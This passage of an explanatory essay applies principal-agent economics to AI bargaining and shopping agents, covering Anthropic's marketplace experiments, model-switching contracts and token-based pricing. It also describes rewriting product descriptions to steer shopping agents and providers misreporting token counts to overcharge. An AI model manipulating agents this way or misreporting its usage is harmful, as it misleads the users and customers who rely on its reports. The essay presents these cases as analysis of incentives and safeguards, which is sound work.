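When an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated buyer effect, but part of it probably reflects differences in what the agents traded, because the averages cover different sets of items. Anthropic warns of a related problem with its seller and buyer estimates. It assigned the models at random, but the agents chose their own deals, so if an agent was better at finding opportunities, the estimates would overstate the effect on bargaining.

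Unlike a used car, a bargaining agent has a value that depends on what other people are using, because its results depend on the agent it meets. When the two price effects are added together, a sale between two Opus agents should cost about 23 cents more than one between two Haiku agents, so the price advantage nearly cancels out if everybody upgrades. The extra deals might partly cancel out too. The market that counted had 186 deals, although every agent in it was an Opus, while the other three averaged about 199. This evidence is weak, but it is consistent with Opus agents taking some of their extra deals from Haiku agents.

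### Whether the users noticed

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Satisfaction was 0.2 points higher with Opus, which could easily be due to chance. Participants also ranked their complete results from the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result (p = 0.345).

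Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this for individual deals, though nobody can rate a deal that their agent failed to make. The rankings are less conclusive, because even if two thirds of all users would prefer their Opus result, a sample of 28 would be too small to detect the preference more often than not. On the other hand, these participants saw four outcomes for the same belongings side by side, while an ordinary user sees only one.

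The price data also suggest how many items a trial would need. Forty-four items sold in both mixed markets with a different model selling each time, and Opus got $3.64 more on average (p = 0.011). Those figures imply that the price difference for a single item had a standard deviation of roughly $9. Someone who wanted a good chance of detecting the advantage would need to sell about fifty items through both agents, which is a lot for one person.

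Akerlof's conclusion changes if users don't suspect that agents differ in quality. His buyers can't identify a lemon, but they know that lemons are common, so in the example they pay at most $10 for an agent worth $10. Unsuspecting users might pay $20 for it. Of the users Anthropic asked, 46% said they would pay for an agent like the one they had used.

Telling the agent to bargain harder didn't help much either. Sellers who had asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for that, the difference was around $1 and statistically insignificant. Buyers who had asked for aggressive tactics paid 56 cents more, which was also insignificant. The agents could follow instructions about style, since one negotiated throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy at its user's request. But participants chose their own instructions,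 so those who asked for aggression may have differed in other ways. Anthropic acknowledges some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents performed. Liang and Xu cite that study as evidence that differences between principals persist when they delegate to agents.

The participants were volunteers from an AI company, trading with colleagues in a market that Anthropic had not made especially competitive, and newer models have since overtaken both models tested. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how large the gap is between the agents on sale now, or whether the general public would notice it. But random assignment makes it credible that the choice of model changed what people paid and received in this market. This one case is enough to refute the idea that users will always detect a worse agent from its results.

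### Newer experiments on delegated bargaining

In *Project Swap* (2026), Anthropic's more controlled sequel, employees at six offices each brought a book to give away. Agents chatted briefly with each participant and then traded the books, and Anthropic repeated every trading session dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected bargaining outcomes more than the instructions did.

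Participants also ranked ten books themselves, and after a five-minute chat the agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The agents' limited knowledge of people's tastes held back the market more than their trading did. This makes agents harder to judge, because a reader who gets a dull book can't easily tell whether the agent bargained badly or knew too little about the reader's tastes. Some errors are more obvious, as when one man's agent in Project Deal bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

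People's preferences among kinds of assistance can also be a poor guide to results. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three, with a different form of AI help each time. An advisor suggested moves, a coach commented on the player's own ideas, and a delegate played on the person's behalf. About 44% of participants preferred the advisor and only 19% the delegate, but only the delegate significantly raised the group's total gains. All three used the same underlying model, and people who followed only some of the advisor's suggestions lost part of the benefit. A platform that ranked agents by popularity would have put the advisor above the delegate, though participants may reasonably have valued control for its own sake.

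These differences could add up if richer users consistently have better agents. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) argues that delegation creates a new source of inequality, and that patterns of use will be hard to change once they are entrenched. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes two proposed remedies: a baseline service for everyone, and credentials that would let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. Credentials would protect a Haiku user from an Opus seller, but would leave that user with fewer trading partners. They also require a reliable measure of ability, which the market lacks.

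### Track records after a model update

An agent's past reputation is useful only if the agent is still much the same. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested this with a mock online shop. They showed AI models a page with eight products in two rows, asked for a good choice for a typical person, and shuffled the products between trials. During the study, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, which users would have seen under almost the same name. Purchases shifted substantially between products, and the favoured row changed from the bottom to the top.

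Models from different companies also made different choices. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. None of these shares is wrong in itself, since the shopper had stated no preferences, but the differences make one model's purchases, or an earlier version's, a less reliable guide to what another will buy.

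Some of the tests had a right answer. When products differed only by 0.1 in average rating, Gemini 2.0 Flash always picked the best-rated one, while GPT-4o failed to pick it 71.7% of the time. When one product was 1% cheaper, GPT-4o failed to pick it in about 25% of trials and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in more than 63%. Akerlof's model puts every agent on a single scale from weak to strong, but a shopping agent can choose well on price and poorly on ratings, so one overall score may mislead a user who cares mostly about one of them.

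Updates often improve agents. Allouah and colleagues found that the newest models they tested almost never failed to follow a stated budget, colour or brand, although earlier ones had. An agent may therefore be more competent than its old record suggests, and its habits may be different. Users can't easily correct those habits, because telling the models to ignore a product's position on the page didn't substantially reduce its influence on their choices.

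Even if its operator changes nothing, an agent that chose well last year may choose badly once sellers have learned what attracts it. Allouah and colleagues had another AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agents. Most rewrites had no significant effect, but about a quarter did, and one raised a phone cover's share of purchases by 23.6 percentage points.

Allouah and colleagues propose public dashboards that would show how each model responds to price, ratings, page position and labels such as "sponsored". A user could then look for a suitable agent without waiting to learn from other people's experiences. The dashboards would need new tests after every model update, and they would give only a general picture because the shop's tests ignore individual tastes.

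### Reputation in a simulated labour market

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a freelancing platform where nobody can see an agent's skill directly, but everybody can see its rating, which depends on the quality of its earlier work. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or gives up that round's income to train. The platform allocates jobs by weighing ratings against prices. In the main experiments, skill is a number assigned by the simulation, so the results concern how models manage a reputation and provide little evidence of how well they do the work.

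Eight language models competed over 100 rounds. GPT-OSS-120B won the largest share of the market, 15.0%, with successful bids that averaged only 55% of the client's budget. GPT-5 came second with 14.2%, despite a rating of 2.80 out of 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rating, 3.36, but won 10.9%. A good reputation helped agents win work in this market, but an agent with a mediocre reputation could make up for it with its bidding.

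The rating formula gives recent jobs more weight, which matters for agents whose quality can change with each update. In one of the paper's settings, each new job reduces the weight of all earlier evidence by 15%. Suppose an agent has a long, flawless record and an update halves the quality of its work. If newcomers start with a rating of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent's rating falls from about 0.93 to 0.69 after five jobs, still well above its new quality of 0.5. Reducing the weight of old jobs faster would correct the rating sooner but make it depend more on luck. A platform could instead start a new record for every version, but users would then have no track record to judge the agent by after each update.

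Even with ratings in place, average client benefit rose from 0.31 to 0.66 on the simulation's scale when Chiu and colleagues replaced a flat fee with payment in proportion to quality. Client benefit improved in every variant they tried. Agents also trained more on average, though this effect was less consistent. Publishing the previous round's winning prices led agents to undercut each other and train less, and winning bids fell from 71% to 61% of the budget.

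Reputation also concentrated the market, because a highly rated AI agent can take on many jobs at once. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 with a single type of work. It fell to 0.24 with 64 types of work and a separate rating for each, because agents could specialise. A shopping platform might rate agents separately for groceries, flights and used furniture, though each rating would then be based on fewer purchases.

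Chiu and colleagues note that free and perfect verification of quality would solve the adverse selection problem and make reputation redundant, and they expect agents would then compete on price alone. But their simulated platform already observes the quality of every finished job, and its reputation system depends on this. The users in Project Deal had no comparable measure of how well their agents had bargained. A platform that hosts thousands of negotiations could estimate this by comparing prices for the same or similar goods, as Anthropic did, but it would need a reason to publish the estimates.

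## Hidden effort and hidden model choice by the agent's operator

A capable agent can still do a poor job if its operator runs it on a small budget. After the user has accepted the terms, the operator decides how many shops the agent checks, how long it reasons before choosing, and which model it runs on. These choices affect the operator's costs, but the user doesn't see them. Clients in Chiu and colleagues' simulation did better when they paid in proportion to quality. Economists use the theory of moral hazard to work out how large such a reward must be and who ends up with the money.

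### The bonus and the rent

Laffont and Martimort start with two levels of effort and two possible results. Suppose a firm hires an agent to negotiate a supply deal. A thorough search costs the operator $3 in computing and gives a 0.8 chance of a good deal. A careless search costs nothing and gives a 0.5 chance. The firm can see whether the deal is good but can't see the search, so its contract sets a payment g for a good deal and a payment b for a bad one.

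The operator prefers the thorough search if

0.8g + 0.2b − 3 ≥ 0.5g + 0.5b,

which simplifies to g − b ≥ 10. It accepts the contract if 0.8g + 0.2b ≥ 3.

If the operator is risk neutral and can afford a penalty, the firm can pay $5 for a good deal and charge $5 for a bad one. These payments differ by $10 and average $3, so the firm does as well as if it could watch the search.

With limited liability, b can't fall below zero, and the bonus for a good deal has to be $10. The operator's expected pay is then $8, which leaves it a rent of $5 after its costs. A careless operator would also make $5 on average, because half its deals would turn out well anyway, and the firm has to match that to make the thorough search worthwhile. If effort costs ψ and raises the chance of success from π₀ to π₁, the general formulas are:

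- Bonus: ψ/(π₁ − π₀)
- Expected pay: π₁ψ/(π₁ − π₀)
- Rent: π₀ψ/(π₁ − π₀)

The rent makes the firm ask for effort less often. Suppose a good deal is worth D dollars more to the firm than a bad one. Effort adds 0.3D to the expected value. In the first best, the firm wants effort whenever 0.3D is at least $3, which means D is at least $10. With limited liability, the firm has to pay $8, so D must be at least $26.67. If D is $20, a thorough search would create $6 of value for $3 of computing, but the firm does better by paying nothing and accepting a careless search.

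As with hidden costs, a deposit reduces the rent dollar for dollar, and $5 is enough to remove it entirely.

The problem gets much worse when effort makes little difference to the result. If a careless search already finds a good deal 65% of the time, the bonus doubles to $20 and expected pay to $16. The firm then wants effort only if D is at least $107, compared with $20 in the first best. Many consumer purchases are probably like this, since even a careless search for a vacuum cleaner often finds a fair price.

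Better evidence about effort reduces what the firm must pay to induce it. Laffont and Martimort show that the agent's pay should depend on any verifiable signal that is informative about its effort, a result they credit to the economist Bengt Holmström. Suppose shops' records indicate a thorough search 90% of the time when there was one and 30% of the time when there wasn't, regardless of how the deal turned out. If the firm pays a bonus only when the deal is good and the records indicate a thorough search, a thorough operator earns it 72% of the time and a careless one 15%. A bonus of $5.26 is then enough to induce effort, the rent falls from $5 to 79 cents, and the firm wants effort whenever D is at least $12.63.

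The rent is also useful because it gives the operator something to lose. Rasmusen (2005), in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, describes an executive who can't be fined and whose contract is therefore worth 12.5, although other jobs offer only 5. Economists call such pay an efficiency wage, and in repeated dealings the threat of dismissal can replace part of the bonus. An operator that makes $5 a job has a similar reason to keep its customers. But customers can leave over poor work only if they notice it, and the participants in Project Deal apparently didn't notice when they had the weaker model.

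The principal may itself be an AI system that hands out subtasks. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirshner and colleagues in which language models acting as the principal chose between incentive contracts, bonuses and trust. It reports that the models preferred enforceable incentives to trust, and that more deliberation moved their behaviour closer to equilibrium.

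### When the agent dislikes risk

Risk aversion causes a separate problem, even for an agent that can afford penalties. A fixed fee protects the agent from bad luck but gives it no reason to make an effort. A bonus for good results provides that reason, but because results depend partly on luck, the agent demands extra pay for bearing the risk.

Laffont and Martimort give a formula for the cost. With moderate risk aversion (r = 0.1 in their notation), the agent in the example would make a visible effort for a guaranteed payment of $3.45. If the firm can't see the effort, the cheapest contract pays the agent $6.25 after a good deal and charges it $3.75 after a bad one. The average payment is $4.25, which includes a risk premium of 80 cents. The firm now wants effort only if D is at least $14.17, compared with $11.50 when it can see the effort.

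The 80 cents only compensates the agent for risk, whereas the $5 rent under limited liability makes the operator better off. A large operator, whose luck averages out, should need almost no risk premium, but a small specialist with four large clients might insist on one.

### Rewarding what can be measured

So far the agent has had only one task. But a shopping agent has to find a low price and should also check that the product suits the user and that the seller is likely to honour the warranty. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that rewarding the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest.

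Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores, which may lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Another is home remodelling, where delays are common and easy to prove, yet contracts seldom penalise them. They argue this is because a penalty for lateness would make the builder hurry at the expense of care and good advice, which the owner can't easily measure. They prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, and the agent can shift attention freely between measured and unmeasured work, the best linear contract is a fixed wage, even if the agent is risk neutral.

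In less extreme cases some commission is worthwhile. If the firm can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all, their formula reduces to

best commission = B₁ − dB₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and d is how much unmeasured effort the agent gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. Suppose that every extra minute on price takes half a minute from checking suitability. If a minute is worth $1 on either task, the best commission is 50 cents. If a minute spent on suitability is worth $2, the best commission is zero, although the firm values lower prices and can measure them perfectly.

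The argument for low commissions depends on the agent doing some of the unmeasured work without being rewarded for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point, so a builder on a fixed wage still takes some care. An operator does not enjoy paying for computing. Rasmusen compares two versions of the problem. If the agent must spend all its time on the two tasks, a flat wage leads it to divide its time equally between them. If it can also be idle, a flat wage produces no effort on either task, and rewarding the measured task does no harm because there was no unmeasured effort to displace.

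The operator of an AI service may have committed to a fixed computing budget for each purchase. In that case, a reward for low prices will shift computing from checking warranties to finding low prices. If the operator can instead cut the budget without anyone noticing, the bigger danger is that the agent barely examines anything. A firm should therefore find out whether the budget is really fixed before it follows the advice to pay a flat fee.

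Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing jobs so that one worker does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. This is cheaper with software than with people. One agent could search for prices on commission while a second, on a flat fee, rejected unsuitable products. The second agent's operator would have no commission to draw effort away from screening, but the flat fee would give it no incentive to screen well, and it could still save money by doing very little.

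### What pay-per-token pricing rewards

Firms that use a language model through a cloud service usually pay a fixed price per token, a unit of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. This appears to pay the provider for effort, but the payment depends on the provider's own count of the tokens.

Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, point out that the same text can correspond to different numbers of tokens. A model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider can instead report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for an identical answer. Competition could make this worse, because a dishonest provider can advertise half its rival's price per token, report twice as many tokens, and win customers while earning just as much per answer.

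One remedy is to make providers disclose the probability of each token. Many services let a model choose only among the most likely next tokens, up to a cut-off such as 95% of the total probability, so a customer could challenge a token outside that range. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest version of an answer that passes this check is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always succeeds. But a provider can cheat without finding the longest version, using a simple method they describe that splits a few tokens, checks whether the result passes, and reports the true tokens if it doesn't.

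In a test on 600 prompts, at a setting that makes answers more varied than usual, a provider running Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, could overcharge by up to 11.2% with a 99% cut-off, 1.8% with 95% and 0.28% with 90%. At the 99% cut-off, its gain was still above 10.5% after paying for the checks. The experiment shows that overcharging can be profitable and hard to detect, but it is not evidence that any real provider does it.

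One proposed way to stop providers from misreporting how text was split into tokens is to charge by the character. If two ways of splitting the same text had different prices, the provider would report the more expensive one, so a scheme that removes this incentive must charge the same for both. Any text can be split into single characters, so if the bill is a sum of token prices, it must equal the sum of the prices of the characters. The simplest such scheme charges the same for every character.

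A provider that switches to charging per character can keep roughly the same average margin by multiplying its token price by the average number of tokens per character. At $10 per million tokens and four characters per token, the new price would be $2.50 per million characters. The margin on individual answers would vary, because some text needs more tokens than other text of the same length. Artola Velasco and colleagues found that a provider with a previous margin of 20% would still profit on 92.4% of Llama-3.2-1B's answers. The unprofitable answers tended to be in languages other than English, so a provider might be less willing to serve those languages. The theorem allows different prices for different characters, which could help with languages that have their own script.

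Pay-per-character pricing removes the provider's incentive to split text into more tokens. The provider would still earn more from long-winded answers, as Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge, and could still run a cheaper model than the customer ordered. The pricing also works only for text that the customer can count. If the provider bills for hidden reasoning, the customer would have to trust the reported length, unless statistical audits could expose false reports.

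Under a flat subscription, the operator gains nothing by reporting extra tokens, but it saves money whenever the agent uses fewer. The operator is tempted to substitute a cheaper model under all three kinds of pricing, because none of them depends on how good the answer is.

### Paying for the quality of generated text

In *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) propose addressing model substitution by paying the supplier according to an automatic score. In their example, a healthcare provider orders summaries of medical notes from the best model available, but the supplier secretly sends some of the requests to a cheaper one. The healthcare provider might attribute a poor summary to chance.

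With two models and a pass-or-fail score, this is the limited-liability problem again. Suppose the better model costs $3 more per task and passes a test 80% of the time, while the cheaper model costs almost nothing and passes 50% of the time. To make the operator choose the better model, the customer must pay $10 for each pass, or $8 per task on average. If a harder task cut the pass rates to 16% and 10%, the payment per pass would rise to $50, but the average would still be $8. This fits Saig and colleagues' finding that the payment scheme for programming tasks depended on the models' relative success rates, not on the tasks' difficulty.

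The customer usually doesn't know the supplier's computing costs, so Saig and colleagues design contracts that need only an upper limit on the cost difference between the models. If the true difference is $3 but the customer can rule out only differences above $4, it pays $13.33 per pass, or $10.67 on average. The supplier still does best by using the better model, but the customer overpays by $2.67 on average. In their experiments, not knowing the costs made the contracts only slightly more expensive.

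They also prove that designing such a contract is equivalent to designing a statistical test of which model wrote the text. A test that often mistakes the cheap model for the good one requires larger payments, but the contract is still possible with noisy scores as long as they carry some information. For conversation, another language model scored the answers. Among schemes in which pay never falls as the score rises, the best one paid nothing for a poor answer, a standard amount for most answers and a larger amount for exceptional answers.

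These contracts work only as well as the score measures quality. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, although passing the tests doesn't guarantee that the code is easy to maintain. A language model acting as judge might give higher scores to confident or polished writing, and a supplier paid according to those scores has a reason to provide it. Holmstrom and Milgrom described the same problem with paying teachers according to their students' test scores. It is likely to be worst for the tasks where customers most need outside help to judge quality.

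### Choosing a model and a token budget in secret

Saig and colleagues treat the choice of model as the supplier's only hidden decision. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, add a second one, how many tokens the model may use for reasoning. They assume that the principal can measure the quality of the result and pays the operator a share α of its value.

Extra tokens help a lot at first and then less and less. For a model with a quality ceiling M, x tokens produce quality

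q = M(1 − e^(−kx)),

where k determines how quickly the quality approaches the ceiling. If a token costs c, the operator chooses x to maximise αM(1 − e^(−kx)) − cx. It keeps adding tokens until the last one earns only what it costs:

αMke^(−kx) = c.

The very first token adds quality worth Mk, so the operator doesn't start at all unless its share exceeds

τ = c/(Mk).

Sreenivas and Larson call τ the activation threshold. When the operator's share α exceeds τ, the operator spends ln(α/τ)/k tokens and delivers quality M(1 − τ/α), of which the principal keeps (1 − α)M(1 − τ/α). A larger share raises quality but leaves the principal a smaller fraction of the value, and the principal's payoff is highest at α = √τ.

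Suppose τ is 0.04 and work at the model's ceiling would be worth $100. The principal offers the operator a share of 0.2 and receives work worth $80. It pays the operator $16 and keeps $64. The operator spends $6.44 on tokens and makes a profit of $9.56.

If one party owned the model and received the whole value of the work, it would use twice as many tokens and reach $96 of quality. The total gain after computing costs would be $83.12 instead of $73.56. In this model, the principal's best share leads to exactly half the efficient number of tokens for any τ. This result comes from the assumed shape of the quality curve and probably wouldn't hold for a different one.

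A flat fee on top of the share does not change how many tokens the operator uses or which model it picks. Selling the firm to the agent would again be efficient if the operator could pay in advance, but limited liability rules that out.

### The share at which the operator switches models

Suppose the operator can choose between a cheap model and a more capable, more expensive one. If the cheap model has the lower activation threshold, the operator uses it when its share is small. As the share rises, the operator gains more from extra quality and, at some share θ, switches to the more capable model, at which point the token budget jumps. This switch can occur at a share of 1 or less only if the more capable model is the efficient choice.

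If the better model has the lower threshold, the operator always uses it, despite its higher price per token. A model that costs more per token can cost less overall when it needs fewer tokens to reach a good answer.

The principal has to take θ into account when setting the share. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their curves to real models, for example two versions of Llama 3.2 on mathematics problems. The 1-billion-parameter version had a ceiling of 50% correct answers, and the 3-billion-parameter version had a ceiling of 82%. Sreenivas and Larson assumed that the larger model cost four times as much per token. They also allowed for the tokens a model must use before it can answer anything, which came to 134 for the smaller model and 177 for the larger.

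If only the larger model existed, the formula √τ would give the operator a share of about 23%. But at that share the operator makes more money from the smaller model, so the principal keeps about $35 per task instead of the expected $49, if each percentage point of accuracy is worth $1. If the principal raises the share to 37%, just enough to make the operator switch to the larger model, it keeps about $45.

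### Testing the predictions

Sreenivas and Larson tested the theory with pairs of small open models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma families. They used 2,962 competition mathematics problems from MATH and 12,032 questions on many academic subjects from MMLU-Pro. The fitted curves matched the models' accuracy closely, with R² between 0.983 and 0.999.

A simple learning algorithm then played the operator. In each of 2,000 rounds it received a random share, chose a model and a token budget for 16 questions, and saw its profit. It didn't know the fitted curves. These are the shares at which it learned to switch to the larger model in the same family:

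| Models | Questions | Predicted share | Learned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | MATH | 0.367 | 0.409 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | MMLU-Pro | 0.589 | 0.633 |
| DeepSeek R1, 1.5B and 7B | MATH | 0.731 | 0.817 |
| DeepSeek R1, 1.5B and 7B | MMLU-Pro | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Gemma 4, E2B and E4B | MATH | 0.255 | 0.286 |
| Gemma 4, E2B and E4B | MMLU-Pro | 0.339 | 0.286 |

The learned share was within 16% of the prediction in all ten pairings where the theory predicted a switch, including pairs from different families. The algorithm didn't switch in the four pairings where the theory predicted no switch. A second algorithm, acting as the principal, tried 21 possible shares over 3,000 rounds against a trained operator and also settled near the predicted optimum.

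The agreement is encouraging but less surprising given that the operator's algorithm worked with the share and its logarithm, the same quantities that appear in the theoretical profit formula. A simpler algorithm showed similar trends but learned more slowly. Sreenivas and Larson also chose the larger models' token prices, in most cases so that a switch would occur. The experiments therefore support the way the model predicts switching, but they don't show that 37% is a realistic commission for an AI service.

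Language models were less precise when they played the operator. Sreenivas and Larson gave Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 35B and DeepSeek R1 70B the costs, the profit goal and a record of the last 20 decisions. All three used the larger Llama model more often as the operator's share rose. Qwen and DeepSeek also used it too often when the share was low, which cost the operator money and benefited the principal. But all three used fewer tokens than would have been most profitable, so a principal paying the theoretically correct share would have received worse work than the formula predicts.

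### Whether to pay a share or a bonus

Much of the loss in Sreenivas and Larson's theory comes from paying the operator a fixed share. In the $100 example, the principal could instead offer $12.88 for work that reaches $96 of quality and nothing for anything worse. That payment just covers the necessary tokens, so the operator would accept, and the principal would keep the full $83.12. This works because luck doesn't affect quality in the basic theory.

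Because results vary by chance, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly on average will sometimes do much worse on a batch of 16. An operator that could lose its whole payment through bad luck will want a higher price for the risk or a lower target. An all-or-nothing target also gives the operator reason to relax once it has reached the target, or to give up when it falls too far behind. A fixed share avoids this because each additional correct answer always earns the operator the same amount.

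Holmstrom and Milgrom had already shown in 1987 that such linear contracts, which pay in proportion to the final result, can be optimal when a risk-averse agent can adjust its effort continuously and see its results so far. Their argument fits a firm that buys thousands of similar answers a month better than a user who buys one vacuum cleaner. For a large batch, a good compromise might be to pay in proportion to measured quality and set a minimum standard, provided that checking the work doesn't cost more than the contract gains.

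Saig and colleagues' contracts work better when the customer doesn't know the supplier's costs, since Sreenivas and Larson's formula for the best share requires them. Sreenivas and Larson's contracts work better when the supplier can save money by cutting short the right model's reasoning. A contract designed only to rule out the cheaper model could leave the customer paying for the expensive one while the supplier allows it very little reasoning.

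## Hidden prices and hidden search effort together

A contract can pay for quality only if there is a way to measure it. When an agent buys a standard product, the obvious measure is the price, which the user can read on the receipt. But the user can't tell from the receipt whether a high price came from an expensive market or too little searching, and the operator has a reason to blame the market.

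Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, built the standard model for this kind of problem, with a regulator that sees a utility's costs but not the reasons for them. Laffont and Martimort give a version with two types, which fits purchasing with little change:

price paid = market condition − effort

The market condition is the price the agent would pay without searching. Effort is the amount by which searching lowers that price, and an effort of e costs the operator e²/2.

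Suppose a firm orders a set of office furniture. The market condition, in thousands of dollars, is 2.0 in an easy market and 2.4 in a hard one. Both are equally likely, and only the operator knows which applies. Taking the first $100 off the price costs the operator $5, but going from $900 off to $1,000 off costs $95. If the firm also knew the market condition, it would want the agent to search until taking another dollar off the price cost a dollar. This happens at an effort of 1, which takes $1,000 off the price. The agent would then buy the furniture for $1,000 in the easy market or $1,400 in the hard one, and the firm would pay $500 for the search.

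If the firm can't see the market but keeps offering $500 for a purchase at $1,400, an operator in the easy market can claim that the market is hard. It then needs an effort of only 0.6, which costs $180, and keeps $320. In general, if the firm asks for an effort of e in the hard market, the easy-market operator's rent is

e²/2 − (e − 0.4)²/2 = 0.4e − 0.08.

Asking for less effort in the hard market therefore lowers the rent in the easy one. If the firm relaxes the hard-market price by a dollar, it saves 40 cents of rent when the market is easy and loses 1 − e dollars when the market is hard. The best effort satisfies 1 − e = 0.4, so e is 0.6 and the rent falls from 0.32 to 0.16, or $160. Effort in the easy market stays at 1, because lowering it would not reduce any rent.

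| Policy | Easy market: price and fee | Hard market: price and fee | Firm's average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm sees the market | $1,000 + $500 | $1,400 + $500 | $1,700 |
| Hidden market, full effort in both | $1,000 + $820 | $1,400 + $500 | $1,860 |
| Hidden market, best menu | $1,000 + $660 | $1,800 + $180 | $1,820 |
| Same fixed total in both markets | $1,000 + $900 | $1,400 + $500 | $1,900 |
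| Reimbursement, no reward for searching | $2,000 + $0 | $2,400 + $0 | $2,200 |

Hiding the market condition costs the firm $120 on average. The operator gets $80 of that as expected rent, and the other $40 is waste from too little searching in the hard market. If the furniture is worth less than $2,140 to the firm, the firm does better not to buy it when the market is hard.

Laffont and Martimort call this "false moral hazard". Once the operator has chosen a price, the market condition determines how much effort the operator needs, so the firm really faces a hidden-information problem.

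### A fee schedule for a purchasing agent

The menu's contract for the easy market is in effect a fixed-price contract. The firm pays $1,660 for the delivered furniture, and the operator keeps whatever it doesn't spend, so it searches fully and has $160 left. An operator in the hard market would lose $240 on this contract, so it doesn't choose it.

The hard-market half is a cost-sharing contract. The firm reimburses the purchase price and adds a fee of $180, minus 60 cents for every dollar of the price above $1,800. In the hard market, the operator searches until it gets the price down to $1,800, and it just covers its costs.

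If the fee also rose by 60 cents for every dollar below $1,800, an easy-market operator would take this contract, buy at $1,400 and collect a fee of $420. After $180 in search costs it would keep $240, more than the $160 from the fixed-price contract. To prevent this, the firm can stop the fee from rising once the price is below $1,800, or let it rise by at most 20 cents per dollar. If it prefers a plain 60% share, it has to raise the fixed price to $1,740, and its average cost goes back up to $1,860.

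The awkward kink at $1,800 comes from assuming only two market conditions. If the market condition is equally likely to be anywhere between $2,000 and $2,400, the same method gives a menu of plain linear contracts. Here are three of them:

| Market condition | Target price | Fee at the target | Operator's share of savings and overruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $1,000 | $820 | 100% |
| $2,200 | $1,400 | $460 | 80% |
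| $2,400 | $1,800 | $180 | 60% |

The operator picks a target price before it buys. A lower target comes with a higher fee but makes the operator pay a larger share of any overrun, so promising a low price in a hard market is unprofitable. Laffont and Martimort show that linear contracts like these also work when luck affects the final price. Small differences above or below the price the search would normally achieve average out for a risk-neutral operator, so they don't change its choices.

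A firm may not need the whole menu. *Simultaneous Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard* (Gottlieb and Moreira, 2011) cites work by Rogerson and by Chu and Sappington in which a pair of simple contracts achieves about three quarters of the surplus. In the two-market example, even a single fixed price of $1,900 achieves 79% of the savings that the best menu achieves over plain reimbursement, and the firm can use it without knowing how likely each market is.

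These contracts are safest for products that are easy to specify. An operator that keeps every dollar it saves on furniture has a strong reason to buy poorly made chairs. The contracts also depend on the receipt showing the price the operator paid, with no rebate from the seller.

### When the two problems interact

In many jobs, results depend on luck as well as effort, so hidden effort is a separate problem from hidden information. How the two problems combine depends on whether the agent chooses its effort before or after it learns the private information.

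Suppose that the sourcing service from the earlier paper example, whose cost was $2 or $4 a pack and which earned a rent of $8 when the cost was low, also has to vet suppliers so that the paper arrives on time. Vetting costs $3 and raises the chance of punctual delivery from 50% to 80%, and the firm can't fine the service for a late delivery. The numbers are the same as in the earlier search example, where the operator earned a rent of $5. Laffont and Martimort show that the two rents add up when the agent knows its cost before it chooses its effort, so the low-cost service gets $13 and the high-cost service gets $5. The firm still buys the same quantities, unless the extra $5, which works like a fixed cost, leads it to stop dealing with the high-cost service.

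The result is different if the service makes its effort before it knows what paper will cost. Suppose it can negotiate supply agreements at that stage, raising the chance of a low cost from one quarter to one half. The rent the service earns when the cost is low now also rewards negotiating. If negotiating costs up to $2, the existing $8 rent is enough to motivate the effort. If it costs $2.50, the rent has to be $10, which lets the firm raise its high-cost order from 4 packs to 5 without making lying more attractive. If it costs $3, the firm can raise that order to the efficient 6 packs. Hidden effort makes the purchases more efficient in this case, although the firm's profit is lower than if it could see the effort.

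*Optimal contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard* (Martimort, Poudou and Thomas, 2023) studies when a firm can deal with hidden cost and hidden effort separately. In the model, an agent privately knows its production cost and can make an effort that may bring the firm an additional benefit. Hidden cost alone distorts only the quantity, and hidden effort alone distorts only the bonus. When both are hidden and the agent has nothing to lose, the firm has to set the quantity and the bonus together, because the money it gives an agent for reporting its cost truthfully can also help to pay for the bonus. Compared with the contract for hidden cost alone, the firm distorts the quantity less and pays a smaller bonus.

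If the agent has enough assets, the firm can again treat the problems separately and use the contract designed for hidden cost alone. So a large enough deposit from the operator would make the contract simpler as well as cheaper.

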